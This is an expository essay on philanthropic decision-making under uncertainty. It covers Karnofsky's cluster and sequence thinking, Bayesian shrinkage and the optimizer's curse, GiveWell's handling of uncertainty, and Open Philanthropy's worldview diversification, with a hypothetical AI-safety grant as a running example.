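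Another argument for cluster thinking, which doesn't depend on hidden mistakes, is that it helps people learn more over time. Sequence thinkers tend to concentrate on the few numbers that dominate their model, such as the value of colonizing space, and these are often the hardest to learn anything about. A cluster thinker can improve his decision by checking many smaller things. He also gives other people a reason to investigate, since they can't persuade him just by claiming that the stakes are higher. Karnofsky expected this to be his least persuasive argument because he found it hard to give convincing examples. In Cotton-Barratt's practical version, if two models that seem equally trustworthy give wildly different answers, one of them is probably badly wrong, and people should find out which rather than settle on a figure halfway between.

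Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters and prediction systems usually combine several models. This claim is empirical, and the other arguments don't depend on it.

### Exploring, deciding and betting on flawed ideas

Karnofsky still uses explicit models. He uses sequence thinking to explore a subject and cluster thinking to make the final choice. In 2014 GiveWell worked hard to estimate what it cost each charity to save a life, then placed limited weight on the answer. He thought the estimates had helped more by making the staff clarify and debate their views than by ranking the charities. GiveWell's other founder, Elie Hassenfeld, has since said that such estimates make up more than 80 per cent of the case for funding a programme. The two statements are compatible if the estimates have become more robust, since cluster thinking gives robust calculations more weight.

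Karnofsky makes an exception for promising new ideas, which he will sometimes back even when cluster thinking suggests they are wrong, because other people may improve them. Backing an idea should expose it to testing and help it develop, and shouldn't get in the way of better bets. Quietly acting on a new idea neither tests it nor helps it develop, and may do more harm than good because the idea is probably wrong in its current form. He therefore thinks it reasonable to promote the philosopher Peter Singer's case for giving much more to charity without giving as much as Singer's argument demands.

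The exception could reverse the foundation's decision on the AI grant. A small project that publishes its methods and invites criticism might be worth funding even if most specialists expect it to fail. The argument is weaker if the project could cause serious harm before anyone corrects it, for example by spreading a technique that also makes dangerous systems more capable. A funder with a lot of money can make several such grants at once, even if they rest on contradictory assumptions.

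### Whether the distinction holds up

In February 2025, tlevin used the distinction to explain a disagreement with people at an Effective Altruism Global conference. They kept asking whether a particular policy or technical success would matter without some other, harder success. tlevin thought the smaller success was still worth having, because the harder one could fail completely and the smaller one could turn out to be very important.

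Suppose a law requires AI companies to report serious incidents, and an analyst assumes that it will prevent a disaster only if governments also sign a treaty, which has a 5 per cent chance of happening. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the reports would prevent the disaster without a treaty, the law's chance of preventing it rises to 14.5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how overlooking one way a policy could work can make it look much less useful than it is.

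When tlevin made the same remark on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that a sequence thinker could easily add the second route to the model. The reply was that sequence thinkers could, but tend to draw models with too few connections and then mistake a helpful condition for a necessary one. The critic doubted that anyone had evidence of this tendency, and thought the term was drifting from Karnofsky's definition, which concerns how people combine perspectives.

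The critic is right about this example. Once somebody can describe how the law would help without a treaty, a better model is enough. Cluster thinking would add other evidence, such as how small policy successes usually turn out. In 2024, tlevin suggested that the more effective political actors in Washington look for small wins that are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. Radical proposals might make their supporters and allies look unreasonable, so advocating an ideal AI policy could set the cause back. But tlevin knew of little systematic evidence, and Tyler Johnston replied with research suggesting that radical activism can increase support for moderate demands, along with some evidence against this. A cluster thinker could count tlevin's observation in favour of the reporting law but shouldn't give it much weight.

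A critic of GiveWell's methods took the objection further, arguing that any sensible analysis seems to involve both kinds of thinking, because every cost-effectiveness calculation combines several assumptions and one can judge each using many kinds of evidence. The critic also asked what GiveWell was trying to achieve if not the most good per dollar. That question confuses the goal with the method of reaching it. Karnofsky begins his post by describing GiveWell's work as an attempt to do as much good as possible with each dollar, but he claims that acting on the highest estimate is often a poor way to do that.

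The other part of the objection is harder to answer, but a reply to the critic gave a useful example. Suppose one programme's benefit per dollar is between 0 and 2, and another's is between -99 and 101. Both ranges have a middle of 1, so a calculation that uses only the middle figure rates the programmes equally, although the second might do enormous harm. Considering many kinds of evidence for each assumption makes no difference if the final number leaves out the uncertainty. If the probabilities across both ranges are accurate and give an average benefit of 1, a donor who cares only about expected value should still be indifferent between the programmes. Karnofsky prefers the first because he suspects that someone who can't narrow the range further probably doesn't know where the middle is either.

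## The case for correcting the calculation for its own error

A donor who shares Karnofsky's suspicion of wide ranges can still calculate if she moves each estimate towards her prior, which statisticians call shrinkage. She gets a single figure for each project, as a sequence thinker would want, but less reliable estimates affect that figure less. The right amount of shrinkage depends on how much the projects' true values differ and how large the errors in the estimates are, and funders rarely know either.

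### How far to shrink an estimate

A beer-rating site can use the number of reviews to judge how reliable a rating is. Estimates of a charity's value have no such count, so GiveWell proposed using the likely size of the error instead, and asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the mathematics. Suppose the true values of the projects a donor might fund follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and the errors in her estimates follow another. The standard deviation measures how wide a bell curve is, and about two-thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the middle. The variance is the standard deviation squared.

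Under Bayes' rule, the donor multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of getting her estimate if that value were the true one. With two bell curves, this amounts to adding two penalties. One is the squared distance from the prior mean, divided by the prior variance. The other is the squared distance from the estimate, divided by the error variance. The value with the smallest total penalty is the most probable one, and it is a weighted average:

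adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 8 when the standard deviation of its error is 0.5, to 5 when it is 1, and to about 0.1 when it is 10.

GiveWell was most concerned about estimates so rough that the right answer could easily be zero or twice the stated figure. An estimate of X has an error of about X, so its weight is 1/X², against a weight of 1 for the prior, and the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, the highest value the formula can give. An estimate of 10 becomes 0.099, and an estimate of 100 becomes 0.01. Above 1, a higher estimate makes a project look worse. GiveWell used this result to justify ignoring a stranger who threatens to harm an astronomical number of people unless he gets ten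 dollars.

Independent evidence raises the maximum adjusted value. If K separate estimates, each as rough as the first, all equal X, their average has a variance of X²/K and the adjusted value is KX/(K + X²). This reaches its maximum of √K/2 when X is √K. The maximum is therefore 0.5 with one rough estimate, 1 with four, and 5 with a hundred. GiveWell accordingly puts much more weight on a conclusion that several unrelated lines of analysis support, as a cluster thinker would.

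The ceiling exists only because the formula assumes that errors grow in step with estimates. If every estimate has the same error, shrinkage never changes their order. The assumption also gives odd results for very small and very large estimates. It treats an estimate of 0.01 as accurate to within about 0.01, however little work went into it. It also implies that, before the prior is taken into account, a project estimated at 1,000 has a 2 per cent chance of doing more than 1,000 units of harm. Some projects may well carry that risk, but a large estimate alone is not evidence that they do.

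### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among many projects gives the donor another reason to shrink her estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagined an analyst comparing three options that are all worth exactly zero. Her estimates have an error of one and are as likely to be too low as too high. If she picks the option with the highest estimate, she will expect 0.85 on average and be disappointed by that amount, because she has chosen the estimate that errs furthest upward. The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30, it is about twice the size of the error, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011).

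The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best one then tends to be chosen on its merits. A mistake in the original paper's simulation made the disappointment appear to shrink faster than it does. For a gap of 1 between the true values, the paper gave an average disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised to 0.54.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
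|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The illusion can be large in practice. Several countries use algorithms to place refugees in cities where they are likely to find work, and published studies estimated that these algorithms would raise employment by 22 to 75 per cent. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, built artificial data in which no placement could do better than random assignment. The usual evaluation method still showed gains of about 60 per cent. The real gains may not be zero, but the method would have shown large gains even if they were. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated the benefits of such data-driven decisions, 53 used this method. Neither accurate models nor separate data for choosing and evaluating a policy removed the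 problem.

An analyst who overestimates the winner may still have picked the right option. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who independently published a similar result in 2007, makes this point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) used simulated experiments to study choosing the best treatment separately from predicting how well it would perform. Corrections often improved the predictions, though no method was best in every setting. The uncorrected averages worked well for choosing the winner. This makes sense if all the estimates are about equally reliable, because shrinking them towards the same prior doesn't change their order. A funder who ranks similar grants may therefore choose well without any correction. But a funder who uses uncorrected estimates to fund everything above a fixed bar will fund some grants that only seemed to clear it.

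Choices do suffer when some estimates are much less reliable than others. The blogger titotal, whose explanation of the curse Gelman recommends, simulated 30 projects whose true effects averaged zero lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. Half were "grounded" projects, whose estimates had an error of 50 lives, and half were "speculative" ones, with an error of 200. Neither group was better. Over 10,000 runs, a speculative project came top 93 per cent of the time and was usually the wrong choice. Funding the best-looking grounded project instead saved nearly twice as many lives.

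The shrinkage formula explains this result. It keeps 80 per cent of a grounded estimate's value and 20 per cent of a speculative one's. On average, the top grounded project is estimated to save about 194 lives and actually saves about 155, while the top speculative project is estimated to save 388 and actually saves 78. After titotal applied the correction, the ranking favoured a grounded project 90 per cent of the time and was right about 75 per cent of the time.

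This all assumes that the two groups have the same spread of true effects. If the speculative projects' true effects were also four times as spread out, their estimates would keep 80 per cent of their value too. On this model, a funder who thinks the true effects of AI projects vary that much more than those of vaccination projects would have no reason to discount the AI estimates more heavily. But she would need evidence for that belief, and a wide spread of estimates isn't enough, because large errors would also produce one.

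In some settings, a spectacular result should even lower one's opinion of the person or method that produced it. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which early success leads to further success, much more strongly in some environments than in others. The most successful people tend to come from environments where early luck has the largest effect, so they may be less able than people who did somewhat less well. Similarly, when a donor doesn't know which estimates are reliable, an enormous figure may be a sign of a poor method.

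### Combining several models

The same weighted average can combine any number of models. Karnofsky's 2014 technical post gives the formula his ideal reasoner would use. If e is a model's estimate of an action's value and u is the likely size of the error in that estimate, the combined value is the sum of e/u² over all the models, divided by the sum of 1/u².

Karnofsky's two bets, on a coin and on a little-known business, each pay $100 if they win, and the investor calculates an expected value of $50 for each. Suppose only a third of her past bets have won, which suggests a value of about $33, and she trusts this second estimate to within $10. If her calculation could be off by $1 for the coin and $30 for the business, combining the two estimates gives almost $50 for the coin and $35 for the business. At a price of $40, she should bet on the coin but not on the business. The price and the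 error sizes are invented, but Karnofsky likewise suggests that such an investor might accept the first bet and decline the second.

The formula can also give absurd answers. Suppose one model values a project at 1,000 with an error of 10, and another values it at 10,000 with an error of 100. The weighted average is about 1,089, with an error of about 10. That figure is implausible under both models, since it is about nine standard deviations from the first estimate and 89 from the second. At least one of the models is probably badly wrong, so Cotton-Barratt's advice applies. Someone who thought each model equally likely to be correct would expect a value of 5,500.

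The two answers differ because Karnofsky's average treats the models as measurements of the same thing, each slightly wrong, while the figure of 5,500 comes from assuming that only one model is right and weighting each by its probability. The second method removes the limit that cluster thinkers want, because a model with a small chance of being right can dominate the result if its figure is large enough.

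A defender of the formula can reply that the stated errors must be too small, since u should include the chance of a serious flaw. If both errors were about 10,000, the formula would also give about 5,500. But the donor would then have to know how wrong her models might be before she combines them, and she often knows least about that.

Karnofsky later added two qualifications. First, the formula assumes that the models' errors are unrelated, so it overcounts the near-duplicate models that worried Cotton-Barratt unless the donor corrects for the overlap. Second, his worked example reports medians, although expected value is a mean. The median, which the truth is equally likely to be above or below, can be far lower than the mean when a few possible values are enormous.

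### Fat tails and unknown errors

Carl Shulman objected that a normal prior describes charity poorly because it makes extreme values almost impossible. If the prior has a mean of zero, a charity ten times as good as one at the 90th percentile lies nearly 13 standard deviations above it, which has a probability of about one in 10³⁷. Yet vaccines seem to do many times more good than most spending in rich countries, and the eradication of smallpox was a larger success still. Shulman also pointed out that if humanity could have a long and prosperous future, some ways of preventing a catastrophe must be extremely valuable. A donor who is certain that no charity is that valuable must therefore hold the strange view that humanity almost certainly has no such future.

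Yudkowsky raised a related problem in the comments on GiveWell's post. Some of the post's charts show a prior and an estimate so far apart that each makes the other nearly impossible. He thought a donor in that position should notice that she is confused instead of averaging the two, much as she should when her models give 1,000 and 10,000.

A log-normal prior, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of value, makes large successes much more likely. In GiveWell's derivation for this case, the donor converts her figures to logarithms, applies the same formula and converts the result back. Suppose a typical project has a value of 1 and about two-thirds of projects lie between 0.1 and 10. An estimate of one million that could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction shrinks to about 16, and an estimate of one trillion with the same uncertainty shrinks to about 250. The correction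 is drastic, but it sets no upper limit on the adjusted estimate, and the larger claim still ends up with the higher value. Shrinkage alone therefore doesn't provide the limit on weight that Karnofsky wants in cluster thinking. The donor also has to believe that larger claims are proportionally less reliable.

The figure of 16 is a median, and the corresponding mean is about 130. A donor who maximizes expected value should use the mean, which makes the project look eight times as good. Karnofsky said his general conclusions also apply to means. He did not construct an example, because extremely fat-tailed distributions, in which very large values are fairly likely, gave unrealistically high means.

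Karnofsky denied that his argument relied on a normal prior. If an estimate contains almost no information, any moderately informative prior will outweigh it, whatever the prior's shape. He also distinguished between how well an action turns out and how good a bet it was. If a naive investor made 100 investments, Karnofsky would expect several to bring enormous gains, even though each had a negative expected value. Similarly, the eradication of smallpox shows that enormous successes happen, but it doesn't show that a donor could have picked one out from a rough estimate. He didn't think shrinkage ruled out giving to reduce global catastrophic risks. A donor who knew the people and the issues well enough could reasonably support a project with a very small chance of success.

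This is a good answer for estimates that are close to worthless. For better ones, the shape of the distributions matters a lot. Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* describes 2,000 hypothetical trials of different projects, in which the projects' true quality varies as much as the random noise in the trials. On average, a project's true quality is half of what its trial showed. But an extreme result is probably real and needs little correction if true quality has much fatter tails than the noise, and is probably a mistake if the noise has the fatter tails. The donor sees only the results, which combine quality and noise, so she may not be able to tell which case applies.

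For some claims, a compromise value is the least likely outcome. Suppose a charity says it has a safe and effective HIV vaccine that costs $20 a dose. It is probably lying or mistaken, but if it isn't, it is one of the best charities in the world, so it is very unlikely to be moderately good. A donor who has to decide immediately may still be right to use an average, but the average doesn't show how much she could gain by checking the claim first. The foundation's AI grant may be similar if the method either keeps working on much more capable systems or fails completely.

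Christian Smith, who was the lead analyst on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, thinks the correction is often unrealistic because the data it needs don't exist. A donor who has no idea how uncertain she is can only guess at a prior and an error size, and Smith doesn't think ignorance always has to be expressed as a probability. His example is deworming in places where most infections are light. The case for it uses a series of discounts and assumptions to extrapolate from a study in an area with much heavier infections and other kinds of worm. Smith doubts that even careful, sceptical people can do this reliably. He recommends using several models, distrusting all of them, and testing their predictions where possible.

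One critic replied that a donor can always specify a prior, and that nobody would have discovered the optimizer's curse without probability theory. The critic added that other methods of choosing have the same problem. If a donor picks the project that looks good under the most models, some projects will score well by luck, and the one she picks will probably disappoint her. This fairly answers anyone who thinks cluster thinking avoids the curse, but it doesn't help the donor find the right prior, and a badly chosen correction could make her decisions worse.

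### How GiveWell handles uncertainty

GiveWell adjusts the inputs to its estimates rather than applying a formal correction to the final figures, as it explains in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023). One long-running trial found that deworming children raised their income as adults by 10 per cent a year. GiveWell counts only 13 per cent of that effect, because nobody has replicated the result and it looks implausibly large next to the small effects on things like schooling. It makes a smaller cut to the trial results for vitamin A supplements, and little or no cut to those for seasonal malaria medicine, because the malaria trials were good and their results were broadly consistent.

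The researcher Noah Haber had instead recommended that GiveWell express its uncertainty about each input as a range, run many simulations, and judge each programme by a low result, such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell objected that this would penalize uncertain programmes twice, because its inputs already include sceptical adjustments. It could remove those adjustments and shrink the final figure towards a prior, which it would prefer to using a fixed percentile. But its staff find it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a programme's overall cost-effectiveness is.

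This works only if the staff examine every input, and GiveWell found some that they had missed. Its figures for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide came from tests so noisy that results within many countries ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It had used each country's average without adjusting it. As a result, it reduced the estimated benefit of bed nets by 59 per cent in Chad but only 14 per cent in neighbouring Nigeria, and it may have sent too little money to Chad. Another calculation implied that rotavirus caused 2 per cent of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, but 36 per cent in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. GiveWell considered the difference implausibly large.

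A formal correction might also change which charities get money. Tanae Rao tried one in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, and New Incentives, which pays parents in Nigeria to have their children vaccinated, fell from second to fourth among GiveWell's top charities. The result depended on how much of the uncertainty Rao included. With an eighth, the ranking stayed the same, but New Incentives fell to third with a quarter and to fourth with half. An evaluator who models only the uncertainty that is easy to measure could therefore get the ranking wrong. Rao calls the approach rough because it relies on a normal prior that is probably unrealistic. Rao also no longer endorses all of the post's arguments. GiveWell could also object that the correction shrinks estimates GiveWell has already adjusted.

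GiveWell did agree to show more of its uncertainty. It planned to publish a 25th-to-75th percentile range for each important input and to run simulations for some of its main programmes. In one illustration, bed nets in Uganda were 18 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, with a range of 7 to 27. GiveWell planned to keep ranking programmes by the central estimate and to use the ranges to find mistakes and decide what to research next.

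GiveWell admits that it doesn't know whether its adjustments make the estimates more accurate, because it almost never observes the true values. Adjusting inputs and running simulations also don't help if a model leaves out an important effect, so GiveWell asks what experts think of a programme, whether the case for it makes sense without the numbers, and whether the organization has a good record. It doesn't always convert the answers into the units of its model, and it cites Karnofsky's argument for cluster thinking as a reason not to. It had not worked out how much weight to give these judgments, or how to apply them consistently across grants.

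## The case for dividing resources among worldviews

A funder that can't settle how much weight each judgment deserves could divide its money instead of trying to combine the judgments. Cluster thinking ends in one verdict on the AI grant, so the losing arguments have no effect on where the money goes. Under worldview diversification, the foundation divides its budget among several worldviews, and staff spend each share by that worldview's standards. Staff who think the long-term future matters most could fund the AI project from their share, while their colleagues spend other shares on vaccines or farm animal welfare.

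### Karnofsky's case in 2016

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky begins with the case for backing only one worldview. GiveWell estimated that its top charity, which distributes bed nets, prevented the loss of a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar, which Karnofsky treated as a year of hen life for one cent. Someone who values hens and humans equally should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good. Someone who values a human 100 times as much as a hen should still prefer the campaigns by a factor of 100, and someone who gives hens no moral weight should think the campaigns achieve nothing. The two causes are about equal only within a narrow range of values, so one is probably far better than the other. A foundation also lacks one of investors' reasons to diversify, because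 it doesn't go bankrupt when its grants fail.

Karnofsky's main reply was that extra money does less good as more of it goes to the same cause. He guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a tenth of the budget does five units of good when spent on the best of ten worldviews and one unit when spent on any of the others. Splitting the budget evenly does 14 units of good, while spending it all on the best worldview does only 10, twice what a tenth of the budget would do there.

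With these figures, concentrating the money on the best worldview beats an even split if that worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Karnofsky conceded that the argument fails if one worldview offers opportunities that are orders of magnitude better. He thought the plausible worldviews were closer than that. He described his reason as something like cluster thinking, because he doubted even his basic way of modelling expected value. His case for dividing the budget therefore depended partly on his already having limited the weight he gave to very large claims.

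He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would be rich. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a short account by the foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, compares them to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split the winnings. If ten people are equally likely to get the whole budget, sharing it gives each of them one unit of good by their own standards. Without the agreement, each has a one in ten chance of two units and otherwise gets nothing. Nobody made this agreement, but it offers a reason to share that doesn't require comparing one person's units with another's.

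Karnofsky's other arguments were practical. His views had recently changed on several important questions, and a foundation with experienced staff in many fields can expand quickly if another worldview comes to look best. It can also advise donors who share its general approach but disagree about, say, animals. Backing several long shots makes its record more informative, because if none succeeded, that would suggest something is wrong with its methods. These benefits mostly apply to large institutions. Karnofsky didn't recommend diversification to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

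### How to divide the money

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed separate "buckets" of money for three main worldviews. Under one, a grant's value depends on its effect on civilization's long-term prospects. Under the other two, it depends on shorter-term effects, and only one of these includes effects on animals.

The update focused more on the difficulty of comparing worldviews at all. Suppose a funder thinks a chicken is equally likely to count for a hundredth as much as a human or a millionth as much. If she measures everything in human lives, a chicken is worth about 0.5 per cent of a human on average, so a human is worth about 200 chickens. If she measures everything in chicken lives, a human is worth either 100 chickens or a million, which averages about 500,000. She would probably give most of her money to chickens under the first calculation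 and to humans under the second, even though her beliefs are the same in both. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to count in human lives but knew of no clear principle for choosing.

Differences of method raise a similar problem. Some people reject long-termism because they distrust speculative calculations about the distant future. A funder who tests their view with an expected value calculation has already assumed that it is wrong. Open Philanthropy considered treating the dispute between sequence and cluster thinking as a reason for separate buckets, but decided it was probably not one of the main divisions.

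A common scale could also make the foundation pass up a remarkable opportunity. In one of the update's examples, a funder estimates that cage-free campaigns do 2,500 times as much good per dollar as ordinary health charities. She then finds a rare-disease treatment that does 1,000 times as much good per dollar as those charities and that nobody else will fund. Under a strict calculation, she would still give every dollar to the campaigns. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for paying for the treatment, and money from a bucket for human welfare would cover it.

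In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described three ways the foundation could allocate its money among worldviews. It could give everything to the worldview with the most at stake, which would probably be long-termism. It could divide the money according to how likely it thought each worldview was to be right. Or it could follow the deals that supporters of each worldview would have made before they knew the facts, so that long-termists would get more money if the risk of extinction turned out to be higher than expected.

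Cotra favoured a mixture, but she was wary of relying much on imagined deals because the result depends on what people would have expected beforehand. It is hard to say, for example, whether factory farms hold more animals than somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution should have predicted. Philosophers have proposed more formal rules for bargaining and voting between worldviews, but Open Philanthropy had not settled on one.

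The 2018 plan instead relied on rough judgments. Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50 per cent of its money for long-termist work and about 10 per cent for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. It also expected to recommend at least $50 million a year each for policy and scientific research, mainly to build expertise and relationships. Karnofsky thought less than 1 per cent for straightforward charity would clearly be too little and more than 50 per cent too much. Some of the foundation's board members worried that without a substantial share for straightforward charity, they might be deceiving themselves about their more ambitious projects.

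### The institutional reasons

Cotra defended this partly as protection for the institution. She saw Open Philanthropy as a bet that careful, broadly utilitarian research could improve philanthropy, and she didn't want that bet to depend on one very specific conclusion. She compared accepting an argument's increasingly strange conclusions to riding a "train to crazy town". The long-termist staff stayed on, while their colleagues got off before they had to abandon every goal except preventing extinction. She wasn't sure that getting off had a rigorous philosophical justification, but she thought an institution shouldn't stake everything on philosophy.

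Alexander Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, took a similar view in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021). He wanted to make "some of that bet" but not all of it, and he didn't think the lack of a rigorous justification was a devastating objection. He also described how one programme had helped another. Open Philanthropy had funded Waitlist Zero, a group that campaigned to let living kidney donors receive compensation. When the pandemic came, Waitlist Zero's founder used some of Open Philanthropy's money to start 1Day Sooner, which argued for deliberately exposing volunteers to COVID-19 in vaccine trials.

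This is one favourable case, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that lessons from animal welfare grants would help much with AI. Berger also expected an organization split equally between long-termism and present-day welfare to recruit staff and raise money more easily than one that worked only on AI risk. Wiblin worried that a foundation might start funding work it didn't believe in for the sake of its image. Berger agreed that this would be wrong if the staff thought they were wasting the money, but he valued the health work for its own sake.

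### What changed after 2016

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, names four worldviews in its current statement, *Worldview Diversification*: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive worldview. In 2018 the foundation set money aside for science mainly for practical reasons, but it now treats scientific progress as a worldview in its own right.

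The main argument has changed too. In 2016 Karnofsky began with an argument from expected value and mentioned a doubt about it, that worldviews might have no common scale. Coefficient Giving now leads with the claim that worldviews may share no scale, because they disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. It offers diminishing returns as a secondary argument for readers who think a common scale exists. It keeps the points about flexibility and learning but drops the imagined agreement among people who don't know who will be rich.

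Coefficient Giving generally divides its money according to how credible it finds each worldview. Under the 2018 update, the division would also have depended on how much each worldview had at stake and what deals its supporters might have made. The foundation says it has no precise formula, and it accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

The new argument is a better reply to someone who says that long-termism has a trillion times as much at stake, because that comparison needs a common scale. But the foundation admits that its claim about scales is philosophically controversial, and the claim addresses only part of the disagreement. Two people who share a scale because they both want to prevent human extinction can still disagree about the facts, such as whether a research programme makes extinction less likely.

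### Inconsistent trade-offs between causes

Fixed budgets for each cause can waste money even if nobody can compare the causes. Suppose that in one year an extra million dollars would save 10 lives or spare 3 million hens from cages, and in the next it would save 30 lives or spare 1 million hens. A foundation could move a million dollars from health to animals in the first year and move it back in the second. Over the two years, it would save 20 more lives and spare 2 million more hens while spending the same total on each cause. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (Sempere, 2023) shows that any scheme with a fixed annual amount for each cause can miss such gains, because it implicitly trades one cause against the other at different rates in different years.

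The foundation could fix this by letting the people in charge of each budget trade with one another, and the 2018 update proposed deals that would send money where it was most useful. Sempere accepts that trading would work but calls it a hack. The exchange rate would depend on who bargained best, and he thinks a funder would probably do better to ask how much she values each outcome and apply the answer everywhere. That assumes she has one settled set of values, which supporters of diversification doubt.

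Stable budgets also have advantages that Sempere's model leaves out. Open Philanthropy found that these budgets helped its specialists plan and saved it from comparing every grant with options in every other cause. Also, no one can currently calculate most of the beneficial trades. Sempere describes estimates for speculative long-termist work as very rudimentary and recommends spending more to improve them. His objection is therefore strongest for causes with reliable estimates, such as global health, and weaker for AI.

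### Which worldviews get a share

The number of buckets can matter as much as the arguments for each one. The 2018 update identified four combinations of views, since both long-termists and near-termists could count animals or leave them out. It merged the two long-termist versions because they supported much the same grants. With equal shares, long-termism would get half the money if the foundation kept them separate and a third if it merged them. Dividing the money in proportion to each worldview's credibility reduces this problem, because someone who splits a worldview in two should also split its credibility.

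The philosopher Richard Chappell objects to the list for a different reason. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* (2024), he supports diversification but thinks the worldview that counts only humans alive in the near term has weak foundations, because he sees little reason to doubt that animals and future people matter. He would replace the three worldviews with pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and high-impact long shots. Health charities would get money because healthy people go on to work and help others, and AI safety would mostly count as a long shot. This division matches the disagreement between sequence and cluster thinkers more closely, since a funder would choose between reliable growth and long shots largely by how far she trusts explicit estimates.

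Commenters replied that Chappell's list would not preserve the existing health programmes. A foundation trying to build capacity might prefer people likely to contribute more, and stop helping those in extreme poverty. Other funders support health work simply because they think saving a life is good in itself. Chappell answered that saving lives costs so much less in poor countries that the priorities might change little. But that depends on the figures, and the objection about motives would remain either way.

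Berger preferred a short list of worldviews but had no principle for deciding where it should end. He thought a funder who adds a worldview for every disagreement will end up spreading her money much as the world's donors already do, and lose any advantage from her own research. His rule of thumb was to use a common measure wherever it gives sensible answers, and to add a bucket only when one consideration might otherwise take the whole budget. If work on economic growth looked about as good as GiveWell's charities, it could compete with them directly. If it looked a million times as good, he might give it about 20 per cent of the money.

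### Whether diminishing returns are enough

A critic could say that a good model of diminishing returns makes the buckets unnecessary, because the funder would put each dollar where it does the most good and move to another cause when the best opportunities ran out. If ten times as much money always achieves twice as much, then in Karnofsky's example the funder should give the best worldview ten times as much as each of the others. The best worldview would then get about 53 per cent of the budget, and the whole budget would do 15.7 units of good, compared with 14 for the even split.

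If one worldview appears 10,000 times as good as the others, as the hen campaigns do to someone who values hens and humans equally, the same model gives each of the other nine worldviews about $190 out of $100 million. The critic is right about worldviews that look similarly good, where the model divides the money better than equal buckets do. But diminishing returns make almost no difference at the extreme ratios that led Open Philanthropy to diversify. To justify diversifying in those cases, the funder needs either the argument that there is no common scale or some limit on very large claims.

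### Whether an AI project helps or harms

None of these ways of dividing the budget shows whether the foundation's AI grant would make people safer. In the 2021 interview, Berger raised the possibility that some work on AI risk increases the risk. He mentioned the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that one of the largest effects of effective altruists' worries about AI was to help bring about the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up progress. Berger didn't claim that Nielsen was right or that the effect was clearly bad, but he thought the question had received too little attention.

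A smaller AI budget reduces the damage from such a mistake, though perhaps not by much. If ten times as much money has only twice the effect, halving the budget cuts the effect by about a fifth, whether the effect is good or bad.

The foundation could also diversify within its AI budget, for example by funding technical research, government regulation and efforts to slow development. It would then not rely on a single theory of how to reduce the risk, but some of the grants might work against each other. And if it can barely tell good projects from bad ones, funding more of them doesn't help much. Suppose it makes ten equal, independent grants, each with a 51 per cent chance of doing good and a 49 per cent chance of doing the same amount of harm. Together they do more good than harm about 40 per cent of the time and more harm than good about 35 per cent of the time, and otherwise they cancel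 out.

Separate budgets could make a harmful grant more likely. The foundation declined the AI grant when it weighed all its perspectives together. If the long-termist staff control their own money and trust the argument from catastrophe, they can approve the grant even if everyone else objects. They could still use cluster thinking to judge their own projects, but dividing the budget doesn't require them to.

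## Formal rules for sharing resources among rival worldviews

Open Philanthropy set its shares by rough judgment, but philosophers have proposed more exact rules. Most of these rules are meant for a person who is unsure which moral view is right and gives each one a credence, or probability of being correct. A foundation can use the same rules to divide a budget among worldviews.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million. It gives 60 per cent credence to view A, on which vaccinating children matters most, and 40 per cent to view B, on which preventing a catastrophe from AI matters most. On each view, a dollar spent on its own cause is worth 1 and a dollar spent on the other's cause is worth 0. A dollar spent preparing for pandemics is worth 0.7 on both, because it saves lives now and makes a global catastrophe less likely.

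If the foundation divides the money by credence, vaccines get $60 million and AI gets $40 million. The result is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Spending everything on pandemics would be worth 70 to both, so a good rule should lead the foundation to fund that shared project.

### Scoring every option on one scale

The most popular rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines an option's choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The foundation multiplies each view's score for an option by its credence in that view, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. In the example, the totals per dollar are 0.6 for vaccines, 0.4 for AI and 0.7 for pandemics, so pandemic work gets the whole budget.

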